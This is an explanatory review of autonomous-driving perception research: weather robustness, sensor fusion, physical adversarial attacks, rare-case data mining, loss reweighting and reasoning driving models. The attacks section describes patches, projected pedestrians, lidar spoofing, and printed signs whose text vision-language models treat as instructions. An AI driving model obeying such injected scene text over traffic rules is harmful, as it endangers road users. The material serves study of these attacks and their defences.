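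Performance can drop sharply even on clean recordings, without any simulation. RoboBEV trained a camera model only on daytime images and tested it on real night images. The model's score fell from 38.7 to 8.5.

### Detecting a sign in time to stop

An average score doesn't tell an engineer whether a car would stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, measured this more directly at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In their simulation, a car with a front camera approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. Its stopping distance in metres is

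s·r/3.6 + s²/(250f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a one-second reaction, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on a wet road with a third of the friction. The team required five image detectors to reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign.

The researchers varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's height and direction at three levels each, and obstruction at four, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. They then tested 1,056 harsher ones. The detectors passed in many of them. Fog and a low sun impaired detection most, but "low" includes a sun 10 degrees below the horizon, so the low-sun result largely reflects darkness.

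Even in clear weather, a parked ambulance that partly hid the sign caused a failure. Average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres, when the car was about a second away from the sign. At night in heavy rain, with the ambulance in the same place, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and dropped to 0.55 three metres later. A planner that responded to every change might start to brake and then stop braking.

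The test put the detectors at a disadvantage, because they had trained on everyday photographs and had no lidar, map or memory of earlier frames. But it was also lenient, because the team kept the dry-road stopping distance even in rain. On a wet road, the car would have to recognise the sign from much further away. A small number of drives with a real car showed similar degradation.

### Real storms and imaging radar

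K-Radar is a dataset of about 35,000 frames recorded in good weather and in fog, rain, sleet and snow. The car carried cameras, lidar and an imaging radar, often called 4D radar. This radar measures height as well as distance, direction and speed, and gives a more detailed picture than ordinary car radar.

In *AW-MoE*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train detectors with a separate final stage for each of seven types of weather. The table shows the detectors' average precision for cars, where a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least 30%.

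| Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging radar | 64.4 | 88.7 | 58.3 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Lidar | 84.0 | 93.5 | 83.4 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| Lidar and radar | 84.2 | 95.3 | 84.4 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| Lidar, radar and cameras | 84.7 | 95.3 | 84.0 | 72.9 | 63.7 |

Lidar was much better in normal weather, but radar did better in sleet and heavy snow. Radar's advantage depended on the weather-specific training. Without it, the same radar detector scored 43.1 in heavy snow, below the lidar detector's 52.9. Radar is also less precise. With a stricter overlap threshold of 50%, it scored 45.3 in heavy snow, compared with 53.1 for lidar and radar together.

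All four systems did better in fog than in normal weather. The fog can't have caused this, so the foggy recordings probably contain easier roads or fewer distant cars. Real data show what storms do to sensors, but they mix the effects of weather and location. Simulation can change the weather and keep everything else the same.

Lin and colleagues found that cameras added almost nothing to car detection in fog, rain or snow, but were very good at identifying the weather. A small image network selected the right final stage of the detector 99% of the time, compared with 71% for a method that used lidar data. In fog, the lidar-based method often selected the wrong stage, and the detection score fell from 95.3 to 11.4.

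Switching between stages in this way is a simple form of adaptation at run time. It works only for the seven listed types of weather, so a dust storm would have to be classified as one of them. Other methods adjust the network while the car is driving, for example by updating its internal averages from recent images. These methods can respond to unlisted conditions, but the car has no correct answers to check against, so it may reinforce its own mistakes.

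### Where to combine the sensors

In early fusion, the software combines nearly raw data, for example by attaching the colour of a camera pixel to each lidar point. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges their lists of detected objects. Most of the models above use feature-level fusion. Separate networks convert the camera and lidar data into grids of features that represent the road from above, and a joint network detects objects from the combined grids.

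Late fusion handles a dead sensor well because the other sensor's detector still produces its list of objects. But it can miss a pedestrian who appears faintly in both sensors' data if each detector discards the signal as too weak. Early and feature-level fusion can combine these weak signals, but the joint network may come to depend on one sensor.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that most fusion methods failed when the lidar input was disrupted. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the fusion network BEVFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 56.2 without cameras and to 0.0 without lidar. A network trained on the cameras alone scored 32.6, so the images contained plenty of useful information that BEVFusion could not use without lidar.

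### Training for missing and damaged data

One possible remedy, called modality dropout, is to remove one sensor at random during training. It did more harm than good when Zhang and colleagues applied it to an otherwise unchanged BEVFusion, using both sensors in half of the examples, only cameras in a quarter and only lidar in a quarter. The score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but the clean score fell from 66.9 to 56.1 and the score without cameras from 56.2 to 44.1.

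The full method, Grace-BEV, trains in stages. It first trains a camera path that needs no lidar. It then freezes that path and trains the parts that set how much weight each source gets, while sensors drop out at random. Finally, it trains everything together in very small steps. This gave 68.3 on clean data, 32.8 without lidar and 63.6 without cameras. Training everything at once from the start gave only 41.6 on clean data and 4.8 without lidar.

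Without lidar, the method performs almost exactly as well as the camera network alone, so it restores the ability to fall back on the cameras, which ordinary fusion training had removed. It helps much less when the lidar still works but returns bad data. In the heaviest simulated snow, it raised BEVFusion's score only from 0.5 to 2.5. The method's main switch also applies one weighting to the whole scene, but *SARFusion* (2026) points out that the more reliable sensor can differ between objects in the same frame, depending on their distance and what blocks the view.

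Training on corrupted images can help with bad weather. In RoboBEV's tests, it raised BEVFormer's score in simulated snow from 18.6 to 38.1, with almost no loss on clean images. The benefit was smaller on real night images, where the model trained on daytime images improved from 8.5 to 12.5, still far below its daytime score of 38.7. Training on images with missing cameras hardly helped.

Engineers can try to repair a detector's input instead of changing the detector. *SenseWeather* (2026) reports that software restored camera images more usefully when it had data from other sensors as well as the damaged image. Restored images that looked cleaner were not reliably easier for other software to interpret. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) applies diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, and uses both simulated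 weather and real fog with visibility between 20 and 100 metres. Such models fill gaps with whatever their training makes likely, which on most roads is empty asphalt, so a restored image could look excellent but omit a fallen motorcyclist.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla uses only cameras, while Waymo and most large Chinese carmakers combine several sensors. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, summarises Elon Musk's reasons for using only cameras. Musk argues that conflicting data from different sensors confuse the system and create more risk than they remove. Tesla built its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, then dropped it, saying it added more noise than signal.

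The measurements partly support Musk. When RoboBEV darkened the camera images but left the lidar data intact, BEVFusion scored 69.3 with lidar alone and 67.9 with both sensors, so adding bad camera data to good lidar data lowered the score by 1.4 points. But the version with only cameras scored 10.8, which is 57 points lower than with both sensors.

Cost used to be a stronger argument against adding lidar. According to the same article, lidar prices in China have fallen to the thousands of yuan, and cars that sell for around 100,000 yuan now have it. But extra sensors still need computing power, calibration and cleaning.

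Tesla can also collect far more camera data than any research group. The benchmarks can't test this advantage, because nuScenes has only 700 training scenes and none of the benchmarks includes Tesla's software. A much larger dataset would probably help cameras at night, when images are noisy but still contain information. More data wouldn't recover what the sensor never captured, such as a pedestrian in front of the sun whose pixels are all saturated.

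A car with only cameras can still be safe in such conditions if it detects the problem early and slows down or stops. Tesla changed how its software controls speed in bad weather in November 2026. The main question in the US investigation of Tesla's low-visibility crashes is whether that software detects in time that the cameras have become unreliable.

Overall, the measurements support using several sensors, especially at night, when lidar works normally, and in heavy snow, when radar becomes more useful. This holds only if the system can still drive safely after losing any one sensor. A fused network that depends completely on lidar is more accurate in good weather but has no fallback when the lidar fails.

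### Deception as a search for the worst case

Unlike weather, which degrades images indiscriminately, an attacker can search for the pattern that most confuses the network. Estimates of how often rare situations occur therefore don't apply to attacks, because someone can print a pattern that would never appear by chance and put it up in many places.

Such attacks work well on research models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car, lower than in simulation because the simulated scenes didn't closely match the real ones. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches against end-to-end driving models in recorded scenes. The patches raised the share of paths that came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one model, DiffusionDrive, but never made the model leave the road or drive the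 wrong way.

Commercial cars have proved harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, tested altered stop signs and speed limit signs on four car models from leading US brands. The attacks came from earlier studies, which had reported an average success rate of 52% against recognition models the attacks weren't designed for. On the commercial cars, the attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, though an attack that did work could work every time.

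One likely reason is that the software keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. This protects against attacks that hide a sign, because they must succeed at every moment when the software might detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the outcomes are independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it throughout the approach. But keeping signs in memory also makes false ones more dangerous, since a false sign with only a 10% chance of being detected at each moment has a 65% chance of being stored.

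Wang and colleagues tested driver-assistance functions, not robotaxis, and their attackers had no access to the cars' software. Attackers who could study a particular system might do better, although Wang and colleagues calculated that some attacks designed with full access to research models would succeed at most 6.6% of the time against a system with this kind of memory. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a related finding that attacks which made a detector fail more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking and planning. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface pulled cars out of their lane before a driver could react.

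An attacker can deceive a car's perception system without altering an object. Ben Nassi and colleagues showed in 2020 that commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla's, could mistake a projected image of a person for a real person. Lasers can also create false lidar returns or suppress real ones. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes convincing false objects harder to create, but attackers may still be able to suppress real returns.

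Vision-language models have a different weakness because they can read. In 2025, Luis Burbano and colleagues reported that text on a printed sign could change these models' decisions in driving tests. A model may read the words correctly but treat them as an instruction rather than as part of the scene.

### Defences

Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) proposes using its own camouflage for this. As with simulated weather, the training works best against attacks that resemble those in the training data, and it often makes the model somewhat less accurate on normal images.

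Certified defences can guarantee that no patch up to a given size changes how an image is classified. In one approach, the software classifies 100 copies of an image, each showing only a narrow strip, and counts the results as votes. If a patch can touch at most 20 of the strips, it can move at most 20 votes from the correct label to a wrong one, which reduces the lead by at most 40. If the leading label is more than 40 votes ahead, no patch of that size could have changed the result. The guarantee doesn't cover a poster over a whole sign or camouflage over a whole car, and narrow strips make small or distant objects harder to recognise.

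Agreement among several camera networks is weak protection here too. Vassilev and colleagues changed the contrast, texture and colour of their simulated stop sign. In clear weather, the average confidence of the five detectors dropped to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres, and the detectors largely agreed on this wrong result.

Comparing different sensors provides a better check, since a projected pedestrian has no matching shape in the lidar data and a false lidar object has no matching image. The car still needs a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree. If it always brakes, an attacker can stop it at will, and fog will cause many of the same disagreements without an attacker. A car that accepts detections from other vehicles must also check for false messages.

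Lidar and radar can't detect that a sign's text is misleading, because the sign itself is a real object. Rejecting signs that aren't on a map would also reject a road worker's temporary stop sign. A safer design would let the language model read signs without letting their words override the traffic rules, and would keep a separate check on proposed paths, as Waymo does.

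## Training experiments that aim at rare cases

Better sensors help little if the software has been trained on hardly any examples of the object they detect. The usual remedy is to find more examples and train on them. Self-driving companies have made this a permanent process, often called a data loop or flywheel.

### How a failure becomes training data

A fleet records far more than it can upload, so the cars need a rule for choosing what to send. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent owned by Tesla, describes one such rule, called a trigger. If the driving network has trouble with tyres lying in the road, engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand pictures of tyres and train a small classifier to recognise them. The classifier takes its input from an inner layer of the network that already runs on the car, so it needs little extra computing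 power. Tesla can send it to the fleet without changing the driving software.

The car then scores its camera images. It saves a recording if the score passes a threshold and other conditions are met, such as the driver having just switched off driver assistance. It uploads the images with the location, speed and steering angle, perhaps no more than once every 30 minutes. People label the images, and the company retrains the network and sends it back to the cars. The patent describes what the company wanted to protect, which may differ from what its cars do today.

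Even a good trigger uploads mostly irrelevant frames. If one frame in 100,000 shows a tyre, and the trigger catches 90% of those but also fires on 0.1% of all other frames, fewer than one upload in a hundred will show a tyre. If an inner layer of the network represents tyres and patches of tar in nearly the same way, which may be why the network confuses them, a small classifier reading from that layer will also separate them poorly.

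A trigger written to find tyres will not find other rare objects. *Mining Edge Cases from Fleet Data*, by Kognic, a company that sells labelling tools, lists more general signals, such as low confidence, disagreement between models, hard braking and a human taking over. Searching for low confidence also returns sensor noise, and it misses cases in which the network is wrong but confident. Searching for hard braking misses errors without it, such as driving smoothly past a stopped school bus.

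Waymo looks for bad driving directly, with software it calls the Critic. For each event the Critic flags, Waymo generates a better manoeuvre and trains on that, so the network doesn't learn to imitate its own mistake. Waymo argues that without a good critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework." But the driving software and the Critic derive from the same foundation model, so they may miss the same problems. The Critic has the advantage of working from a recording, which includes what happened next, and complaints from riders and local people provide an outside check.

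Most recorded driving doesn't help train a model on rare cases. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, said at the CES trade show in 2026 that less than 1% of the data the company's robotaxis collect is helpful, according to Tech Brew's paraphrase. The article doesn't define "helpful", and the figure depends on how good the model already is, since footage of ordinary cars was helpful before the model learned to recognize them. The figure can also change when a company starts driving somewhere new, as when Motional encountered many more pedestrians carrying surfboards in Santa Monica.

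According to Ho (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, an engineer using Motional's search tool, Omnitag, starts by picking a handful of example clips. The tool suggests similar and dissimilar clips for the engineer to sort, and a small classifier trained on the sorted clips then searches the whole archive. Omnitag works on embeddings, lists of numbers that a network computes so that similar scenes get similar numbers. It can use sound and lidar as well as images.

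Motional's *Technically Speaking* describes how the company labels scenes with pedestrians half hidden between parked cars and retrains its model on them. If the car failed to detect the person, human annotators label the scene. If it detected the person but predicted their movement badly, a slower and more accurate perception system can label the scene automatically. Motional releases the retrained model only if it does better on both a special set of pedestrian cases and the full test set. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) mentions twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant updates.

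### Finding rare images in a large archive

The loop depends on search, which performs poorly in the best public test. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) combines 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets, in which people marked every instance of 90 unusual classes, such as donkeys, wheelchairs, firefighters and open bonnets. The labelling took more than a minute per image and over 7,000 hours in total. The researchers published the labels for 344,966 of the images and kept the rest for testing. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of those 344,966 images.

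Some of the classes are common. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, Mostipak counted about 125,000 traffic cones in the published labels, roughly a quarter of all the marked objects, but only 14 donkeys and six medical workers. Nobody selected the images for being unusual, so the rare classes are about as hard to find as they would be in a real archive.

Each search method receives either a description of the class or five example pictures, and ranks every test image. Embacher and colleagues score the ranking by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the relevant images. If the only three relevant images came 1st, 10th and 100th, the score would be (1 + 0.2 + 0.03)/3, or 41%. The table shows the mean score over the 90 classes for some of the methods.

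| Method | Search by text | Search by pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NARADIO | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| NACLIP | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| BLIP2 | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned on SearchAD | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| GroundingDINO | 5.3% | 7.6% |

NARADIO did best partly because it accepts large images and compares the query with each of 4,096 patches, whereas several of the others reduce an image to a single summary. Such a summary can easily miss a hydrant or a hand truck, since the median object in that category covers less than 28 by 28 pixels. Wrong results were typically close in meaning to the query. A search for medical staff returned ambulances, one for open bonnets returned open boots, and one for fog returned dirty windscreens.

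These scores are better than they look for collecting training data. NARADIO's results imply that if 50 test images contained a typical class, about nine of them would be among the first 50 images it returned. Fifty images drawn at random would contain 0.03 of them on average. Someone checking the results would therefore find useful examples quickly but miss most of those in the archive. That is acceptable for training but much less so for testing, because the missed images may also be the ones the driving network handles poorly.

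*Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) proposes a search that needs no query. Software writes a caption for every detected object, turns each caption into an embedding and looks for outliers. This can find objects nobody thought to search for, but only if the detector picked them up.

### Giving rare examples more weight

Once developers have examples of rare cases, they still have to stop ordinary driving from dominating the average error that training minimises. The simplest correction multiplies the network's error on each example by a weight that depends on its class, usually 1/n for a class with n examples. Resampling instead shows the network rare examples more often, which has the same effect on average but avoids the sudden large adjustments that heavily weighted examples can cause.

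In the nuScenes dataset, Mostipak counted 493,322 labelled cars, 1,072 strollers and 49 ambulances. If each label were weighted by 1/n, where n is the number of labels in its class, one ambulance label would count as much as about 10,000 car labels. That is a large weight for so few examples. The 49 labels could come from as few as two ambulances, because nuScenes labels the same vehicle every half second for up to 20 seconds.

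A gentler formula, which Yin Cui and colleagues introduced in 2019, assumes that each further example adds less new information than the last. It sets the weight to

w = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ)

with β slightly below 1. The table uses β = 0.9999.

| Class | Labels | Weight relative to a car, 1/n | Weight relative to a car, Cui's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 1 | 1 |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 460 | 10 |
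| Ambulance | 49 | 10,068 | 205 |

Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton reported in 2019 that the effect of weighting training examples tends to fade as a large network continues to train. A network with enough parameters eventually fits every training example, and multiplying an error of zero by a larger weight still gives zero. Class weights also don't help a network recognize a familiar object in an unfamiliar situation, such as a pedestrian seen only from the waist up, because "pedestrian" is a common class and gets no extra weight.

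A more radical approach is to minimise the largest error instead of the average:

L_max = max ℓ_i

In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) treat training as a game between two players. One adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and the other chooses the training examples, favouring those the network gets wrong. The second player makes half of its choices at random, so that it keeps checking examples that seemed easy earlier.

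Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested the method on small images of faces and other objects. It eliminated all training errors within 30 passes through the data. Ordinary training still had an error rate of 0.13% after 14,000 passes, because by then only one example in 769 still contributed to learning. On new images, the error was 0.14% with the method and 0.35% with ordinary training. But they had first removed every image that an earlier network misclassified, which presumably took out most of the wrong labels and many of the hardest cases. This made the data nearly ideal for the method, since a single wrong label can otherwise dominate the maximum loss. One remedy they discuss is to train on a small random subsample, but in their worked example this requires more than 4,600 rare examples for every bad one, a ratio that driving data are unlikely to reach.

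Their theory is more encouraging. Ordinary examples can rule out most wrong ideas about what a face is, so the rare ones are needed only for the details. For instance, a watermelon can have a face's outline and something like eyes, but no nose or mouth. Suppose rare cases make up a thousandth of the data and the target error is one in 10,000. Learning the rare cases from scratch would take on the order of ten million examples times a measure of the network's complexity. If every remaining wrong idea fails on at least an eighth of the rare cases, the ten million drops to about 20,000. The scaling theorem that Shalev-Shwartz published with Amnon Shashua ten years later reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, largely because it assumes that common cases provide no information about rare ones.

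Worst-group training lies between the average and the maximum. Developers divide the data into groups g, such as night driving or hidden pedestrians, and minimise the largest group average:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters and E_g for the average over group g. After each round, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's average loss and η a step size. With η = 1 and losses that stayed at 0.1 for ordinary driving, 0.3 for night and 0.9 for hidden pedestrians, the last group would have 94% of the weight after five rounds. In practice its loss falls and the weight moves elsewhere.

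Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that this alone made little difference to large networks, since they already fitted every group in the training data. Combined with stronger limits on overfitting, it raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points. Developers have to choose the groups in advance, though, and the worst group may be one the network can't learn from. If dense fog has completely hidden the pedestrians in the image, the algorithm will keep giving more weight to foggy frames and less to everything else.

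### Mobileye's scenario boosting

Mobileye's method, scenario boosting, is close to worst-group training, but software proposes the groups as it goes along. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write the objective as

min over θ of max over s of E_(x,y)∼G(s) [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here, s is a scenario that can be described in words, such as a motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. G(s) generates many variations of it, each with an input x and a correct answer y. The network's output for x is f_θ(x). Training concentrates on the scenario where the network performs worst on average.

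Averaging the loss within a scenario is a sensible protection against bad labels. Suppose one mislabelled image has a loss of 1, the other 199 images in its scenario average 0.02, and 200 images of hidden pedestrians average 0.3. Training on the maximum loss would focus on the mislabelled image. Scenario boosting would compare the scenario averages, 0.025 and 0.3, and select the pedestrians.

An agent called Meteor searches for these scenarios. Mobileye first runs a vision-language model over millions of hours of driving. It writes a description of about 120 words for each clip, scores features such as visibility and rarity, and stores embeddings of clips, single frames and individual objects.

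Meteor then examines the detector's failures one at a time. In Mobileye's example, the detector ranks some clearly visible people too low. Meteor proposes that the detector relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together, and so underrates people whose legs or head are hidden by an object or bulky clothing, or cut off by the edge of the image. It turns this into five searches: "missing body parts", "partial pedestrian body", "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person". It reorders the results, picks the most informative images and runs the detector on them. If the average loss is significantly higher than usual, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the images to training. Otherwise, it treats the original failure as chance.

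This last test is weaker than it sounds because partly hidden people are harder for any system to detect, so a search for them will return images with above-average losses even if Meteor's explanation is wrong. A stricter test would compare them with people who are equally small and badly lit but fully visible. It would also help to cover people's legs in images that the detector gets right and measure how far its confidence drops.

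The quality of the search matters too. Telling a torso without legs from an ordinary pedestrian is the kind of fine distinction that the methods in SearchAD failed to make. Mobileye's system, which uses captions and runs several searches per idea, may well do better, but SearchAD's results are a reason to want performance figures. Neither that post nor Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) gives an error rate for hidden pedestrians before and after training, or reports how training affected detection of fully visible ones. Both are the company's own accounts of a product it wants to promote. The design is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how well it works until Mobileye publishes such a comparison.

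Meteor excludes by design what Mobileye calls black swans, combinations of conditions too unusual to repeat. Targeted training cannot address these. Meteor also works only on errors it can describe in words, and some have no neat description. For example, a detector might fail at a certain combination of contrast, distance and blur that doesn't match any scenario a person would name.

### Adding generated scenes

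When the archive contains too few examples, developers can make more. Mobileye's generator, Genario, takes a failure that Meteor has confirmed and recreates it with other objects, road layouts, lighting and weather. The software can label these scenes automatically because it placed everything in them. Some companies use world models, which are networks that generate how a scene looks and develops.

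Controlled experiments suggest that computer-generated images help most when real examples are scarce. In 2020, Sara Beery and colleagues studied this with wildlife camera pictures, in which many species rarely appear. They added computer-generated animals of a rare class to the real training images. Errors on that class fell considerably and kept falling as the number of generated images grew. Varying the poses, lighting and animal models helped most. This makes sense, since even ten thousand renderings of the same five wheelchairs would not show how other wheelchairs look.

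Adding more generated data eventually stops helping, at least in general image recognition. In 2023, Shekoofeh Azizi and colleagues at Google added images from a diffusion model to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At normal resolutions, accuracy first rose, then declined as generated images outnumbered real ones several times over. Lijie Fan and colleagues reported the same year that image classifiers gain much less from extra generated images than from extra real ones, except where real images are scarce or the test differs a good deal from the training data. Neither study gives a ratio that a driving company could adopt. The turning point depends on how realistic and varied the generated images are, so a developer would have to find it for each kind of scene.

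Experiments with driving data give similar results, but the measured gain can depend on whether the test images are synthetic or real. In the RoboBEV tests, training on artificially corrupted images helped far more in simulated snow than on real night images. A company that tests its fix on the same kind of synthetic scenes it trained on will overestimate the benefit, so it may be wiser to keep some of the few available real examples for testing than to train on them all.

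Synthetic examples can also harm performance on common classes, because they raise the probability that the network assigns to rare ones. Strollers make up about one in 1,300 of the labelled objects in nuScenes. At that frequency, if an object's appearance is 100 times as likely for a stroller as for anything else, the chance that it is a stroller is about 7%. If developers add synthetic strollers until they make up a tenth of the training set, the network will estimate that chance at 92% and start to classify shopping carts as strollers. Heavy reweighting has the same effect. Developers can correct the probabilities afterwards, but they may prefer a partial correction, because braking for a shopping cart is far less harmful than hitting a stroller.

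### Why a repair may not carry over

A network can improve on the new examples without learning what the developers intended, a problem called shortcut learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a model that decides whether to stop or go based on the surrounding cars instead of the reason they stopped. This fails when the car is first in the queue. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described an extreme version in 2019, in which the model's input includes the brake light on the car's own dashboard. The light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light without using any information about the pedestrian the driver is braking for.

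The same could happen with hidden pedestrians. If nearly all the retrieved images show people behind parked cars, the network may learn to recognise a person by a patch of clothing above a bonnet, which doesn't help it detect someone behind a hedge. Splitting the images at random into training and test sets won't reveal this, because both sets will be full of parked cars. Developers could instead leave one type of cover out of training and test the detector on it.

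Training on new cases can also make a model worse at cases it used to handle, since all its behaviours share the same parameters. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually prevent it by mixing plenty of old data with the new. Some conflicts remain even then. For example, a detector that learns to recognise a torso without legs as a person may also mistake a coat on a rack for one.

Regression tests should catch such losses, but an average can hide them. When Mostipak compared two standard detectors on a sample dataset, the one with the better overall score (0.396 against 0.381) did worse on several rare classes. Checking each class separately helps, but the rarest classes have too few examples to give reliable results. Donkeys appear in nine of SearchAD's published images, so a single extra miss would lower the detection rate by 11 percentage points, and nobody could tell whether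 the new model was worse or the miss was due to chance.

These repairs are harder in an end-to-end model. If a detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian, an annotator can draw a box round the person to correct that specific error. An end-to-end model may be trained only on the path that a good driver took. If the pedestrian stayed behind a parked car, the driver probably went straight on, and a model that missed the pedestrian would do the same. Its training error would be close to zero despite the dangerous mistake. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) constructs cases in which the end-to-end approach needs exponentially more examples than a modular one. These cases don't prove that the same gap exists in real driving, but the pedestrian example shows how the problem can occur there.

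Developers of end-to-end models can reduce this problem by also training the network to output objects or occupied space, or by training it in simulation, where the pedestrian sometimes steps out. Waymo's hybrid keeps explicit objects for similar reasons. Explicit objects make a fault easier to locate, but they don't guarantee that a fix will work, as Waymo found after its sessions with school buses in Austin.

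Ed Olson of May Mobility thinks that collecting rare cases for training has a limit. He compared it to Pokémon, a game in which players try to collect every creature, and told Tech Brew that it "doesn't work very well" because cars keep meeting new situations. A 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has seen almost none of these situations but can still work out what to do. Olson is too dismissive if many rare cases are similar to one another, because a good fix would then cover situations nobody collected. But he is right about scenes whose meaning has to be worked out on the spot, such as a road worker holding a stop sign upside down.

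## Tests of driving models that reason about unusual scenes

Some developers hope that models trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts from outside driving can help cars interpret unusual scenes. A vision-language-action model is a model of this kind that has also learned to output a driving path.

### From camera image to path

The model cuts each camera image into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers called tokens. The navigation instruction and the car's recent movements also become tokens. A language model processes all the tokens together and writes a short text, word by word, about what matters in the scene and what the car should do. A final stage produces the car's path. In AutoVLA, this stage picks short movements one after another from a fixed list. In other models, it starts with random points and refines them into a smooth path, much as an image generator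 refines random pixels.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write the two steps as

c ∼ p(c | x), then a ∼ p(a | c, x)

where x is the input, c the written reasoning and a the path. Because x appears in both steps, the network can learn to plan straight from the images and ignore its own text.

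Developers hope that one piece of general knowledge will help a driving model handle many scenes that nobody has filmed. The usual example is a ball rolling into the street. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers that a child may follow the ball and slows down before any child is visible.

### Alpamayo and the split between slow and fast

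*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the Alpamayo models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They combine Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model trained on physical scenes, with a generator that produces paths by refining them. The model's written reasoning is usually one sentence that links a cause to a decision, such as moving left because a stopped truck blocks the right side. NVIDIA first trains the model to imitate annotated examples, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for good reasoning, as graded by another AI model, and for paths that match the reasoning. NVIDIA reports that this second stage improved reasoning quality by 45% and consistency between reasoning and path by 37%.

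Writing text takes time, so many systems pair a slow reasoning model with a fast planner, as Waymo's hybrid does. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small network called the Arbiter estimates from the images how likely the scene is to be complex. If the probability is at least 0.7, the language model fills in a fixed form about the weather, critical objects and free lanes before choosing a manoeuvre. Otherwise, it chooses immediately. Training adds a penalty of −C log P for a complex scene, where P is the Arbiter's estimated probability. C is larger if choosing immediately would have led to the wrong manoeuvre or broken a traffic rule.

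On 574 test scenes, the fast route alone chose the right manoeuvre 73.9% of the time and took 402 milliseconds on average. Reasoning about every scene raised accuracy to 77.9% but took 520 milliseconds, while the Arbiter reached 80.1% in 430 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues suspect that too much reasoning can make decisions worse, and show an ordinary scene in which the full reasoning text described a risk that did not exist and led to needless caution. But the Arbiter was right in only 13 more scenes than constant reasoning.

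### Benchmarks built from rare scenes

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, released that year for training and testing driving models that reason about unusual scenes. It contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. To find the clips, the team used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine more than 100,000 half-minute front-camera recordings at one frame per second. For each recording, Gemini described the scene, summarised how the car behaved, listed anything unusual, and gave a score for rarity and danger.

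| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Routine driving |
| 3–4 | Something unusual that did not affect the car |
| 5–6 | The car clearly had to adjust, for example by yielding |
| 7–8 | Elevated risk, such as strong braking or an evasive lane change |
| 9–10 | Extremely rare, with an imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard |

Human experts checked the recordings that scored 5 or more and accepted 82% of them. They did not routinely check the lower scores, so nobody knows how many good cases Gemini missed. The scoring rule also requires the car to have reacted, so a recording of a driver who should have braked for a hazard but didn't would score low. In the final set, 81% of clips score 5 or 6 and 0.4%, about 80 clips, score 9 or 10. Roadworks make up 43% of the training clips.

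The planning test compares a model's five-second path with the recorded one. The score multiplies a collision term by a term for staying on the road, and then by a weighted sum:

0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human driver

The team's model, nuVLA, scored 65.0 out of 100 when trained only on paths, and 73.1 when it also learned to answer questions about the positions of objects, the right decision and the risks of alternatives. The gain persisted when the team repeated the training with different random seeds. Alpamayo 1.5, a newer version that had not trained on this dataset, scored 50.5. It avoided collisions about as often as several models trained on the data. Most of the points it lost were for ending up far from where the human driver had gone, which isn't always a mistake.

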